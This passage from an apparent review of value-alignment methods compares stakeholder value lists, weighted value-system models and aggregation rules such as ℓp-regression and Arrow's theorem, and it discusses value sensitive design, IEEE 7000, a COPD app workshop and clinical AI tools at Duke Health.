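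In *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits*, Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) tested how well people could apply the list. In four workshops, 17 early-career AI researchers matched the thirteen values to 20 cards, each recommending a step towards responsible AI. Their answers agreed with the organisers' on 17 cards. On the other three, the organisers had chosen accountability and the participants something else. For example, the organisers matched having an ethics committee approve a system's uses to accountability, whereas the participants matched it to human welfare. Almost all the participants struggled with calmness and courtesy, which they found unfamiliar as terms for AI ethics, and four considered them secondary.

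The list also omits transparency. Sadek and colleagues note that value sensitive design often treats transparency as part of trust, although a system can have one without the other. An AI system that reports low confidence in a prediction may seem more honest but less competent. Sadek and colleagues recommend updating the list.

Users of AI saw the same thirteen values somewhat differently. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) surveyed 109 people about system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot, which take priority over users' requests. Nearly 80 per cent rated privacy as extremely important, and freedom from bias and human welfare came next. Environmental sustainability and identity came last. When asked about a chatbot's communication style, many users chose calmness and courtesy, the two values that had puzzled the young researchers.

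The researchers' and users' views on politeness aren't directly comparable, because the researchers were sorting recommendations for building AI and the users were judging how a chatbot should talk to them. Comparing practitioners with the public properly requires surveying both groups with the same questions about the same system. Sadek and colleagues do cite earlier evidence that different groups define and rank responsible-AI values differently, and the disagreement over accountability in their own workshops is consistent with it. In the study described earlier, users and practitioners also disagreed about whether fairness was open to compromise.

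The form of the question also affects the answers. Neumann and colleagues' respondents gave every value an average of at least 3.3 out of 5 when they rated the thirteen values one by one. They could rate one value highly without rating another lower. When they could choose at most five values for each type of instruction, freedom from bias overtook privacy, which fell to third place on average. A team that wants to know what stakeholders would give up should therefore limit how many values they can choose.

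### Do lists impose the researcher's categories?

Critics of value lists argue that people end up answering in terms they would never have used themselves. For instance, the worker in the HM-Req example complains about privacy, but privacy is not among the 56 values in ValueCompass's version of Schwartz's list. HM-Req records his complaint as "freedom", so someone who saw only the label would not know what he meant.

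The first ValueCompass survey reported "a world at peace" as one of only five values that people did not want AI to uphold. But the statement under that label asked whether AI should "participate in democracy and embrace diversity". Respondents had reason to object to software taking part in democracy, and doing so did not mean they rejected peace. The label "national security" also changed its meaning between the two versions. In the first it belonged to a statement about keeping people free from danger, and in the second to one about protecting a nation from its enemies. Comparing the results by label would therefore mean comparing answers to different questions.

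Some of Schwartz's values also make little sense for a machine. About 30 per cent of respondents in the first survey considered wealth, spiritual life and devoutness irrelevant to AI, and some explained that AI is a tool and has no values of its own. Herrmann and colleagues want stakeholders to define what values mean in each context instead of relying on predefined interpretations.

Without shared terms, researchers can't compare stakeholders. Lenberg and colleagues could measure division between engineering teams because everyone answered under the same four headings. If each engineer had written a paragraph instead, the researchers would have had to use their own judgement to sort the paragraphs into categories. Herrmann and colleagues partly accept this, since comparability is one of their requirements.

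Lists can also help the people critics want to protect. A manager planning a meeting about a benefits system may never think of contestability, and the claimants may not know they could ask for it. In Sadek and colleagues' workshops, some participants said the cards had given them ideas they would not otherwise have had.

When a team introduces a value list may matter more than whether it uses one. If stakeholders first speak in their own words, in an interview or a workshop, the team can match what they said to a shared list, add values that the list lacks, and keep the original words beside each label. HM-Req keeps a sentence for each choice, but has people choose from the list first. The first version of ValueCompass added missing values, but took them from research papers rather than stakeholders.

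### Five tests of a framework

Five tests show how far the complaint that frameworks are lacking applies to these schemes. Three come from the parts of a value system: which values people hold, what those values mean in the setting, and which take priority when they conflict. The other two, levels and change over time, come from Herrmann and colleagues' requirements.

| Scheme | Values held | Meaning in the setting | Order under conflict | Individual, organisation, culture | Change over time |
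|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's questionnaires | Yes, for life in general | No | A general order of priorities | Individuals, with a separate theory for cultures | Only by repeating the survey |
| Yurrita and colleagues | No, researchers choose them | Partly, through criteria | No, only likely tensions | No, only four audiences | Left to a wider review process |
| ValueCompass | Yes, as ratings | Partly, through a scenario | No | Individuals, averaged by country | No |
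| HM-Req | One per stakeholder and requirement | Yes, in the stakeholder's own sentence | No, only a prompt to negotiate | Only roles in a project | Only if the team updates the entries |
| Thirteen-value list | No, a prompt for asking | General definitions only | No | No | No |

Schwartz's questionnaires fail the second test by design. He defines a value as a belief that "transcends specific situations", a phrase Shen and colleagues quote. This generality lets him compare people in 82 countries, but it also means a hospital can't use his results to decide what "fairness" should mean in its triage tool. The schemes made for software are better at specifying what a value means, but they lack much of the evidence that supports his.

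The five schemes are weakest at handling conflicts between values. A team may know that a nurse ranks safety above efficiency without knowing how many false alarms she would accept to catch one more emergency. To decide that, the team needs weights or some other rule for trading one value against another, and none of the schemes supplies one. Yurrita and colleagues and Pfister and colleagues deliberately leave these trade-offs to discussion. This is reasonable when the stakeholders can meet in one room, but much harder when thousands of families are involved.

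Values at different levels are hard to compare because each level has its own vocabulary. Herrmann and colleagues suggest Schwartz's theory for individuals, a model by the management scholars Cameron and Quinn for organisations, and Geert Hofstede's dimensions for national cultures. *Schwartz Value Theory* (2015) describes a different set of values that Schwartz uses for cultures, arranged in a circle with three axes. A hospital manager may care personally about benevolence while speaking for an organisation that prizes control, and no common scale relates the two. The software schemes also do not record whether she is expressing her own values or the organisation's when she picks one.

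Psychologists have given more attention to how people's values develop and shift over time. A team could repeat a questionnaire every year, but it would still have to decide how large a shift in the answers would justify rebuilding the system. None of the schemes gives a threshold.

The complaint therefore holds for the order of values when they conflict, the relation between levels, and revision after launch, but not for the vocabulary of values itself. Combining Schwartz's priorities, HM-Req's written reasons, and Yurrita and colleagues' criteria would cover more of the five tests than any one of them does, but a team would still lack a rule for deciding how much of one value to give up for another.

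## Mathematical definitions of value systems and ways to combine them

Some computer scientists have proposed definitions that give each value a numerical weight, which supplies the rule that value lists lack. With these weights, a program can estimate people's priorities from their choices and calculate a compromise between several people. The calculations are simple enough to work through by hand, which shows where they depend on assumptions that stakeholders might reject.

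### From values to a ranking of options

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, start with a set of options, such as train routes, and a set of labels for the relevant values, such as "comfort". They then build up the definition in four steps:

1. For each value, an alignment relation ranks the options by how well they serve that value, with ties allowed. An alignment function expresses this ranking in numbers, so a more comfortable route gets a higher number for comfort.
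2. The grounding is the set of these rankings, one for each value. It gives the labels their meaning in this setting.
3. A person's value system is one overall ranking of the options, derived from the grounding.
4. A value system function reproduces the overall ranking with weights, which are positive and add up to 1.

If *A*₁(*e*) is option *e*'s alignment with value 1, and *w*₁ is the weight a person gives that value, then

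score of *e* = *w*₁ × *A*₁(*e*) + *w*₂ × *A*₂(*e*) + … + *w*ₘ × *A*ₘ(*e*).

The value system here is a ranking of options. The priorities among values, which the term usually suggests, are in the weights.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a slightly earlier form of this definition with two car routes. One goes through a congested city centre and is quicker but burns more fuel, and the other follows a highway. Suppose Ines gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, as the driver in the paper's example does, and Tom gives it four times the weight. The alignment scores are penalties, so a score closer to zero is better.

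| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Ines's score (weights 0.67 and 0.33) | Tom's score (weights 0.8 and 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | −1.8 | −2.0 | −1.87 | −1.84 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −1.80 | −1.92 |

Ines takes the highway and Tom drives through the city. They share a grounding, since both accept that the city route is quicker and the highway cleaner. They also agree that efficiency matters more than cleanliness. They differ only in how much fuel they would burn to save a given amount of time, and the preferred route switches from the highway to the city when efficiency's weight passes 0.73. The hospital's cut-off set the same kind of exchange rate by treating one missed emergency as equal to fourteen false alarms.

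However, the meaning of "twice as important" depends on the units. If the researchers measured time in units half as long, the efficiency figures would double to −3.6 and −4.2, and Ines's two-to-one weights would then favour the city. To set weights, a team therefore has to ask stakeholders about specific amounts, such as how many minutes a litre of fuel is worth, rather than ask them to rate efficiency and sustainability out of ten.

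The distances between options on each value matter as well as their order. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues show this with three options. A person ranks option A best on the first value and worst on the second, ranks B the opposite way, and ranks C in the middle on both. Overall, the person likes C least. Suppose the best option on each value scores 1 and the worst scores 0. If C scores 0.3 on both values, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce the person's overall ranking. If C scores 0.3 on the first value and 0.7 on the second, no weights can. Both sets of scores fit the same answers about which option serves each value better.

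### Learning weights from choices

Since few people could state their weights, these researchers infer them from choices. They use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons between two options:

probability of preferring *e* to *f* = exp(score of *e*) / (exp(score of *e*) + exp(score of *f*)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives 73 per cent. The program starts with arbitrary numbers, compares the model's predictions with people's recorded answers, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors.

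The program learns the grounding from answers about which of two options serves a particular value better, and the weights from answers about which option the person prefers overall. The 2025 method gives priority to the grounding, because otherwise the program could predict choices well with a "comfort" score that had nothing to do with comfort.

The method in the 2026 paper on agents can also learn weights from behaviour, such as the turns a driver takes on the way to work. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the weights under which the observed behaviour would have been the best available. Behaviour alone reveals little about the options people reject. For example, if someone always chooses *a* over *b* and *c*, we can't tell which of *b* and *c* is better. The method therefore learns the grounding from comparisons and uses behaviour only for the weights.

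They also assume that people act rationally on their values, so a driver who takes the highway out of habit would look like an environmentalist. Similarly, the program could not distinguish a nurse who prefers the loose cut-off for her patients' sake from one who prefers it because she fears blame, unless fear of blame was among the values it started with.

### Groups within a society

Averaging everyone's weights can produce a value system that nobody holds. The 2025 paper therefore defines the value system of a society as one shared grounding, several value systems built on it, and an assignment of each person to one of these systems. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends this definition to sequences of actions.

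Putting everyone in one group gives the shortest description of a society, while putting each person in a separate group gives the most accurate one. To balance brevity and accuracy, the researchers measure representativeness, the share of people's choices that their group's weights reproduce, and conciseness, the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree. The program assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict that person's choices, recalculates each group's weights, and repeats both steps.

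A test of the 2025 method used a Swiss survey in which 388 train travellers each chose between two routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, price, number of changes and interval between trains. One set of weights for everybody reproduced 80.7 per cent of choices, and separate weights for three groups reproduced 84.5 per cent. About 262 travellers cared almost only about comfort, 88 mainly about time and 38 mainly about cost. The data given to the program did not include the purpose of the trip, but business trips were more than twice as common in the time group as in the whole sample, and shopping trips were nearly twice as common in the cost group. The groups therefore reflect real differences, but these may be differences between trips rather than between travellers. For example, the same person may choose a fast train when an employer is paying and look for a cheap one on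 a personal trip.

Other results give reason to doubt that the weights measure people's values. The researchers assumed that a route was more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains, but nobody asked the travellers. In 28 per cent of cases, one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains. The program could then rank either route as more comfortable, and the researchers suspect that it did so in whatever way fitted the travellers' choices. With a single group, comfort received 99 per cent of the weight. When the researchers removed the mechanism that gave priority to the grounding, comfort's weight fell to 50 per cent and cost's rose to 35 per cent.

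A model with no values, which treated the 388 travellers as one person, reproduced 96.4 per cent of choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that a weighted sum of simple values can't fully explain people's choices, and they accept the lower accuracy in return for weights that people can read. But since one model for all the travellers did better than dividing them into three groups, some of the apparent disagreement between them may come from the simplicity of the formula.

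The 2026 experiments used only simulated people. In one, 15 firefighters with five different sets of weights balanced professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives whatever the consequences). The program usually found four groups and reproduced 96.8 per cent of preferences in comparisons not used in training. In the other, 28 car drivers had 14 sets of weights for reaching their destination, safety and comfort, and the program reproduced 90.8 per cent of preferences with four to six groups. Because the simulated people followed the weighted formula, these results show that the program can find such weights when they exist, but not that real firefighters have them.

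### Combining several people's weights

If a hospital uses one triage tool for all groups, someone has to combine the groups' weights. According to the guidelines *Finding our common moral values* (2025), researchers had so far proposed only one method for aggregating value systems.

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, look for the consensus that lies closest to everyone's answers. If person *i* gives the answer *x*ᵢ and has influence *s*ᵢ, their method, called ℓp-regression, finds the number *x* that minimises

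(Σ *s*ᵢ × |*x*ᵢ − *x*|^*p*)^(1/*p*).

The parameter *p* determines how much large disagreements count compared with small ones. Suppose a patient gives privacy a weight of 0.9, a nurse 0.8 and a manager 0.1, and all three have equal influence.

| *p* | Consensus | Total distance from the three answers | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 (the median) | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.6 (the mean) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
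| Infinity | 0.5 (midway between the extremes) | 1.1 | 0.4 |

With *p* = 1, the patient and the nurse get nearly what they want, but the manager is far from the result. With *p* = infinity, only the largest distance counts, so the manager gains, and the nurse could give any answer between 0.1 and 0.9 without changing the consensus of 0.5. The choice of *p* also affects whether people have a reason to exaggerate. The manager could lower the *p* = infinity result to 0.45 by answering 0 instead of 0.1, but this would not change the *p* = 1 result, which is the median.

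The hospital cannot calculate which *p* to use. Lera-Leri and colleagues call *p* = 1 utilitarian, because it minimises total disagreement, and *p* = infinity egalitarian, because it favours the worst-off member. They write that choosing the parameters means deciding whether to lean towards the majority or towards divergent opinions. This choice is a value judgement, and the stakeholders may disagree about it as much as they do about privacy. "Worst-off" here means the person whose answer lies furthest from the consensus, not the one with most to lose. In the example, the egalitarian rule helps the manager, although the patient would suffer most if the hospital leaked medical records.

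Lera-Leri and colleagues applied the method to survey data from 34 European countries. They measured each country's preference for religiosity over permissiveness by the share of people who said religion was important to them. With equal weights for all countries and *p* = 1, the consensus preference for religiosity was 0.504, almost exactly balanced. When they weighted countries by population, it fell to 0.444, and the consensus view of adoption by same-sex couples changed from negative to positive. With *p* = infinity, the preference for religiosity was 0.58 under either weighting, because the formula no longer includes the weights. This is the midpoint between Georgia at 0.94 and Czechia at 0.22, so the other 32 countries had no effect on it. The researchers present the study as an illustration of the method, not as a finding about Europe.

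*Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) adds data from a consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Residents divided 100 points among six policies and explained their choices in writing. For each resident, a program scored each value by adding up the points given to the policies relevant to it. In the paper's example, a resident splits the points 30, 40, 10 and 20 among the first four policies. Cost-effectiveness, which is relevant to all four, scores 100, and self-determination, relevant only to the first two, scores 70. Leadership and cooperation tie at 80. If the resident's written reasons mention cooperation but not leadership, the program ranks cooperation higher. Residents didn't have to rank abstract values, and their written reasons can correct a wrong inference from the points about why they chose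 a policy.

### Several agreements instead of one

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) objects that a single consensus may represent nobody and that people have no way to reject it. In its method, each person has a value system and a limit on how far they will move from it. The method links people whose value systems are close enough for both to accept. Each person's position then moves step by step towards those of the people they are linked to, but is also pulled back towards where it started. The method cuts links when two positions are too far apart and adds links when they come close. Each group that remains connected ends up with its own agreement.

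People resist change more on the values they weight most heavily. In the privacy example, if all three would accept only small changes, the patient and the nurse would form a group and the manager would stay alone at 0.1. The pair would settle on about 0.88 instead of the midpoint 0.85, because the patient cares more about privacy and so concedes less.

The researchers applied the method to 876 participants in the Dutch consultation. The tightest limits produced 45 groups, with one large group and many groups of one person. Loosening the limits reduced the number of groups to 8, then 3, then 1. When there were eight groups, one ranked the policy of making the municipality a major supplier of sustainable energy first and another ranked it last, a disagreement that a single consensus would have hidden. In the European data, moderate limits produced two groups, one of mainly Eastern European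 countries plus Italy and Portugal, and the other of mainly Western European countries.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that people's value systems were much closer to their group's agreement than to the single consensus produced by Lera-Leri's method. This is a weak test, because dividing people into smaller groups of similar members tends to bring them closer to their group's position, and someone alone in a group matches it exactly. The researchers also did not ask the residents how far they would compromise. They set the same limits for everyone, based on the distances between participants, so the method has not yet shown which agreements people would accept.

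Separate agreements help when each group can have its own version of a product or policy. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could adopt different energy policies in different areas, and a chatbot can have different settings for different users. But patients in one emergency department share a queue, and Boston's schools shared a fleet of buses, so groups in these situations still have to negotiate with each other. It may help them to know how many positions there are and who holds them.

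### Arrow's theorem and the ways around it

Suppose a hospital is choosing among three designs, A, B and C, for its triage tool. The nurses rank them A, B, C; the managers B, C, A; and the patients C, A, B. Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority voting on each pair therefore produces a cycle, not a ranking.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. When there are at least three options and at least two people, no rule can turn individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet all of these conditions:

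- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders X and Y, and not on where they place Z.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

The theorem shows that no universal formula satisfies all of the conditions, so designers have to choose which one to give up. A particular set of stakeholders may still agree, and a rule that violates one of the conditions may still be acceptable to everyone it affects.

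Borda voting avoids the problem by giving up the third condition and awarding points for each place in a ranking. Another solution is to use majority voting only where the structure of people's preferences prevents circles. If everyone has an ideal cut-off for emergency alarms and likes other cut-offs less the further they are from it, majority voting produces no circles and the median person's ideal wins, as it does in aggregation with *p* = 1. The hospital's three designs do not fit this pattern, because in any ordering of the designs, one group ranks the middle one last.

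Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule receives only rankings. Numbers can show how strong preferences are, for example that the nurses barely prefer A while the patients strongly object to it. The economist Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility remains even with numbers, unless the rule can compare strength of preference between people. Aggregation by distance makes that comparison by assuming that a patient's 0.9 and a manager's 0.9 mean the same thing, but one person may use the extremes of a scale more freely than another.

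Lera-Leri's method does not always avoid the problem. The 2022 version combines people's preferences separately for each pair of values. If people give only yes-or-no answers and *p* is 1, this is majority voting on each pair, so three stakeholders who ranked three values the way the hospital's groups rank the designs would get the same circular ranking. The problem did not arise in the European example because it had only two values. The 2024 version, used for the Dutch data, combines the positions of values in people's rankings. This always gives a consistent order, but for the three stakeholders above it would give a three-way tie.

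### Values that people refuse to trade

A weighted sum implies that enough of one value can make up for any loss of another, which many people reject. The users in the study of practitioners described earlier regarded fairness as beyond compromise. Similarly, a patient may hold that no reduction in waiting times could justify selling medical records. Giving privacy a weight of 0.9 would misrepresent this patient's view, because a large enough reduction in waiting times would still outweigh the loss of privacy.

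Designers can instead treat such a value as a constraint. They first remove every design that sells records, then use weights to choose among the rest. They can also put the values in strict order, so that a lower value matters only when options tie on the higher ones. Some researchers model value systems this way. But a strict order gives implausible results for matters of degree. If safety always came before efficiency, the hospital would have to accept any number of false alarms to catch one more emergency, and nurses responding to them all would have no time for anyone else. Constraints can also conflict, as when one stakeholder refuses any recording of ethnicity and another insists on checking the tool for racial bias.

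Defenders of weights can reply that institutions make these trade-offs whether or not they admit it. A hospital that sets a cut-off has given a weight to missed emergencies, and a stated weight is easier to challenge than a hidden one. This argument is persuasive for resources such as nurses' time, but less so for a promise of confidentiality, because a patient may object to the hospital weighing that promise against other things at all.

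Philosophers also use "incommensurable" for values that people cannot rank against each other, which is different from refusing to trade them. Joseph Raz proposed a test for such cases. Someone might think neither a career in law nor one in music is better than the other. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law should make that person prefer law. If it doesn't, the careers were not equal either. The 2025 definition of a value system excludes such cases because it requires people to rank every pair of options or declare a tie. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge, however, that incommensurable values can leave human preferences incomplete.

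A program could handle this by using a range of weights and recommending an option only if it ranks first throughout the range. If Ines said only that efficiency deserves between 0.6 and 0.8 of the weight, the program could recommend neither route, because the ranking switches at 0.73, and would have to leave the choice to her. For a design decision with many stakeholders, it would show which options remain open and leave the choice among them to discussion.

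### When stakeholders do not share a grounding

The definitions of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also depend on people agreeing about which option serves each value better. The researchers consider this reasonable in areas such as medicine, but accept that it may fail in multicultural societies, and note that "fairness" can mean either balanced give and take or an equal division of work. To detect such disagreement, they define a measure called coherence, which is how well one grounding fits everyone's answers. Coherence reached its maximum in the Swiss study, but the researchers had generated the answers from a single set of rules. The simulated firefighters and drivers also shared a grounding by design, so none of these experiments tested whether real people share one.

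Lera-Leri and colleagues do not need this assumption, because they combine people's judgements of what serves a value before they combine the priorities. But combining judgements can give absurd results. In their example, wearing black to a funeral shows respect in Western cultures, while Asian cultures favour white. If one mourner scores black at +1 and white at −1, and another does the opposite, the average is 0 for both colours. The consensus would be that clothing colour has nothing to do with respect, which neither mourner believes.

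Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues avoid such averages by letting people with different groundings form separate groups. But their figures do not distinguish a difference in meaning from a difference in circumstances. In their example of four friends choosing how to travel, one rates sharing a car as safer than driving his own because he thinks he drives badly. He may mean exactly what the others mean by "safety", in which case driving lessons might change his rating but more discussion of the concept would not.

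When stakeholders mean different things by the same word, a team can split it into separate values and let each stakeholder weight them. In Boston, "equity" could have been split into two values, equal shares of the unpopular start times and a lighter burden on families with inflexible jobs. The district and the civil rights groups could then have agreed on which schedule served each value better while still disagreeing about the weights. To score schedules on the burden on families, the district would have needed to find out parents' working hours and child care costs.

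## Value workshops and clinical tools in health care

Before anyone can weight or combine stakeholders' values, a team has to find out what those values are and turn them into something engineers can build. There are several design methods for this. Health care is a hard test of them because the people who pay for a clinical tool, the staff who use it and the patients affected by its advice often want different things.

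### Value sensitive design

Value sensitive design, the source of the list of thirteen values, is the best known of these methods. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, divides the work into three kinds of investigation, which a team repeats as it learns more.

- In a conceptual investigation, the team works out whom the system affects, directly or indirectly, which values are at stake, and what each value means.
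- In an empirical investigation, it studies people through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments. It might ask how they rank competing values, and check whether they act as they say they do.
- In a technical investigation, it studies the technology. A video link that shows colleagues a blurred view of an office, for example, gives the occupant more privacy than a sharp one but tells the colleagues less.

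An early project on cookies, the small files that websites store on a user's computer, combined all three. The researchers first defined informed consent by five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and a clear chance to agree or refuse. They then checked two web browsers against these criteria and found that in 1999, as in 1995, the browsers accepted every cookie by default without telling the user. Finally, they redesigned a browser, evaluating it as they worked. The evaluations led them to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, because people who face constant requests for consent begin to answer without thinking. If they had kept their original definition, they would have built a browser that met it but tired its users with requests.

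### From a value to a requirement

Programmers need to know what a value such as privacy requires before they can build it into software. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed a values hierarchy for this purpose. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) describes its three levels: values at the top, then norms, which state what respecting a value means in a particular setting, and then design requirements. A team can work down from a value, or start with an existing requirement and ask what it is for.

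IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?* applies the hierarchy to autonomy. One norm is that the system should not steer users' decisions. The resulting requirements are that it always show the available options, give information about the alternatives and set out the pros and cons of each. Another team could start from the same value and arrive at different requirements, because the steps from value to norm to requirements are not deductions.

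Much depends on how the team understands the value. Van de Poel gives the example of privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible, store it anonymously and delete it after a while. If privacy means control, the app needs a screen where patients choose who sees what, and a database that records their choices. On a third view, privacy means that information goes only where people find it appropriate, for instance to a doctor but not to an employer. The designers then have to find out beforehand what people expect and build the app to match. An app designed for secrecy might delete readings that a patient who wanted control would have chosen to show a new doctor. The hierarchy makes this choice of meaning visible, but the team still has to make the choice.

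### The IEEE 7000 standard

IEEE, an international association of engineers, approved a standard in 2021 that turns similar ideas into a process for organisations. The International Organization for Standardization adopted it the following year. An article in Technology and Society lists its four main processes:

1. Concept of operations and context exploration. The team describes how the system will work, where, and whom it will affect.
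2. Value elicitation and prioritisation. Stakeholders consider the system's benefits and harms, its effects on people's character, and the duties it might breach. The team groups the answers into values and ranks them.
3. Ethical value requirements. The team turns the priority values into requirements, which may concern the software or the organisation around it.
4. Risk-based design. The team works out what could prevent the system from meeting each requirement and chooses features that reduce the danger.

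The questions in the second process come from different schools of moral philosophy. Bednar and Spiekermann (2022) concluded in *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* that each school encourages a different perspective on the same technology, and they recommended using several schools.

A fifth process, transparency management, runs alongside the others and has the team keep a register of the values it found, their priorities and the requirements it derived from them. According to ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), values should be traceable through the description of the system, the requirements and the design. An auditor could then trace a feature of the hospital's triage tool, such as an alarm that nurses can silence, back to the value that led to it. Herrmann and colleagues asked for this kind of record. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics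 by Design* (2020) also recommends that organisations employ a "value expert", who understands both ethics and engineering, to guide the project.

Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) write in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* that various case studies have tested the approach, though both researchers belonged to the group that drafted the standard. The standard is voluntary, and organisations that use it still choose which stakeholders to consult. According to its scope statement (IEEE, 2021), it also gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness and privacy. A hospital could therefore complete every step without learning which definition of fairness its triage tool should meet.

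### An app for chronic lung disease

In *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tried to turn stakeholders' values into rules for software. They worked with Aerial, an app for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), whose symptoms can flare up dangerously. Aerial estimates the risk of a flare-up from a 12-item questionnaire and measurements of blood oxygen, lung function and temperature, then gives advice ranging from breathing exercises to contacting a health professional at once. The advice adds to doctors' workload if it is too cautious and can harm the patient if it comes too late.

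The researchers held three main sessions, each with different people.

| Session | Who attended | What came out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Focus group | A family doctor, a doctor's assistant, a pharmacist and two COPD patients | Material for two fictional users and three scenarios about responsibility |
| Value identification (2 hours) | Three people from TNO | Ten values |
| Value specification (2.5 hours) | A pharmacist, a children's nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who has COPD | Rules for when the app should give which advice |

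In the second session, participants read the scenarios, spent five minutes writing down what the app should do and why, and then compared their answers. They found it hard to name values, even with a list of common health care values. They mostly gave personal examples, which the facilitator restated as values and checked with them where possible. The researchers categorised the rest afterwards.

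The participants debated whether the app should send a smoker to the doctor more often than a non-smoker who looks after himself but would like to see a doctor now and then for company. The smoker may have worse symptoms. One participant said that smoking habits were private and that the app should not discriminate by lifestyle. Another pointed out that an app that ignored smoking would relieve symptoms without addressing their cause.

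The researchers derived ten values from such discussions: trustworthiness, patient autonomy, patient well-being, sustainable health care, responsibility, pressure on health care, privacy, transparency, fairness and tradition. They then cut the list to autonomy, well-being and pressure on health care, dropping privacy and fairness, which had been central to the argument about smokers. They shortened the list partly to save time, and chose values that had been prominent in the discussion and that differed in how abstract they were and whose perspective they reflected.

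### How autonomy became a rule about medication

The researchers next used the research literature to break each value into "contributors", measurable things that raise or lower it. For example, pain and stress affect well-being. The contributors to autonomy included the patient's knowledge of the illness, the chance to make decisions, social support, and therapy adherence (how closely the patient follows the prescribed treatment).

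In the last session, participants picked the contributors that mattered most and ranked them on a board. Each contributor had a five-point scale, on which participants placed coloured chips to show what advice would be acceptable at each level: care at home without medication, medication, or contacting a professional. They added shortness of breath because pain is less typical of COPD. Ziegfeld and colleagues list therapy adherence and lifestyle as the other choices, but also write that the group left lifestyle out because it overlapped with adherence.

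The rules thus represented autonomy as adherence. In an earlier pilot, participants had decided that moderate pain usually calls for medication, but that a patient who does not take medication should see a doctor, who can explain why it matters and find out what is stopping the patient from taking it. A programmer could implement this directly as a rule that recommends a doctor when pain is at level 3 and adherence is at its worst level.

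The group kept the label "autonomy", but its meaning shifted to adherence, which is closer to obedience. A patient who weighs a drug's side effects and decides against taking it is exercising autonomy, yet scores badly on adherence. Decision possibility and knowledge of the illness, which participants had included among their individual choices, are closer to the usual meaning of autonomy. They would have led more naturally to requirements like those in the IoF2020 example, such as showing patients their options.

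Pressure on health care had even less influence. The participants considered staff shortages uncommon in COPD care and agreed that the app should not take them into account. They also agreed that when contributors pointed to different advice, the app should give the most cautious. If three contributors each independently called for a doctor on one day in ten, the app would send the patient to a doctor on 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, of days. In the previous session, a participant had objected to sending patients to the doctor "for every cough".

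Participants had ranked the contributors by spacing them on the board to show how much each should count, but the cautious rule always adopts the strictest recommendation, so those weights never change the advice. The three clinicians might have found it harder to agree if someone who managed a surgery's appointments had taken part.

Ziegfeld and colleagues were testing a workshop format and have not built the rules into Aerial, so nobody knows how the rules would affect patients. They acknowledge that they did not compare their method with others and had not yet steered participants towards the conflicts that surfaced in the earlier workshop. They want to repeat the workshop with more representative participants, and they leave open how to reconcile patients' priorities with those of health insurers and how to turn the results into a mathematical model. The sessions do show that a small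 group can settle on specific rules in an afternoon when the questions are about consequences, rather than mainly about goals as in Boston's consultation.

### Sponsors and clinicians at Duke

An AI tool can still fail after a hospital introduces it if its users have reason to avoid it. Kellogg, Sendak and Balu studied 15 AI decision-support tools over five years at Duke Health, an American hospital system (*AI on the Front Lines*, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2022).

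One tool failed within three weeks of its launch. The leaders of an intensive care unit wanted to prevent overcrowding, and research had shown that patients with a particular type of heart attack did not need intensive care. Developers spent a year building a tool to help emergency doctors identify these patients. The tool benefited the intensive care unit, but the emergency doctors had to enter extra data. Managers and intensive care staff could also see when an emergency doctor had ignored the tool's recommendation. One doctor commented that doctors did not need a tool to tell them how to do their job.

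Cardiologists wanted a tool for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, to identify low-risk patients who could be treated outside the hospital. The developers asked emergency doctors what made such discharges difficult and learned that they had no easy way to arrange follow-up care, so the developers worked on getting these patients clinic appointments. Hospital leaders also began to assess emergency doctors on how well they identified and triaged low-risk clots, which their performance measures had neglected.

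A tool that predicted chronic kidney disease mainly benefited kidney specialists, but its alerts would go to primary care doctors, who already received too many. Duke created a post for a clinician who monitored more than 50,000 patients, checked each alert against the patient's records and passed on only the convincing ones. The specialists, rather than the primary care doctors, helped clean the data. Developers also made charts showing what share of patients with a given score later developed the disease, so the doctors could set the threshold for "high risk" themselves.

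Duke's changes altered the doctors' interests, through their workloads and incentives, but did little to their values. The cardiologists and the emergency doctors presumably both wanted low-risk patients to recover safely at home, but they disagreed about who would do the extra work. A value workshop could easily miss a problem like this, because a doctor with too many alerts may describe the problem as a matter of autonomy when the remedy is another member of staff.

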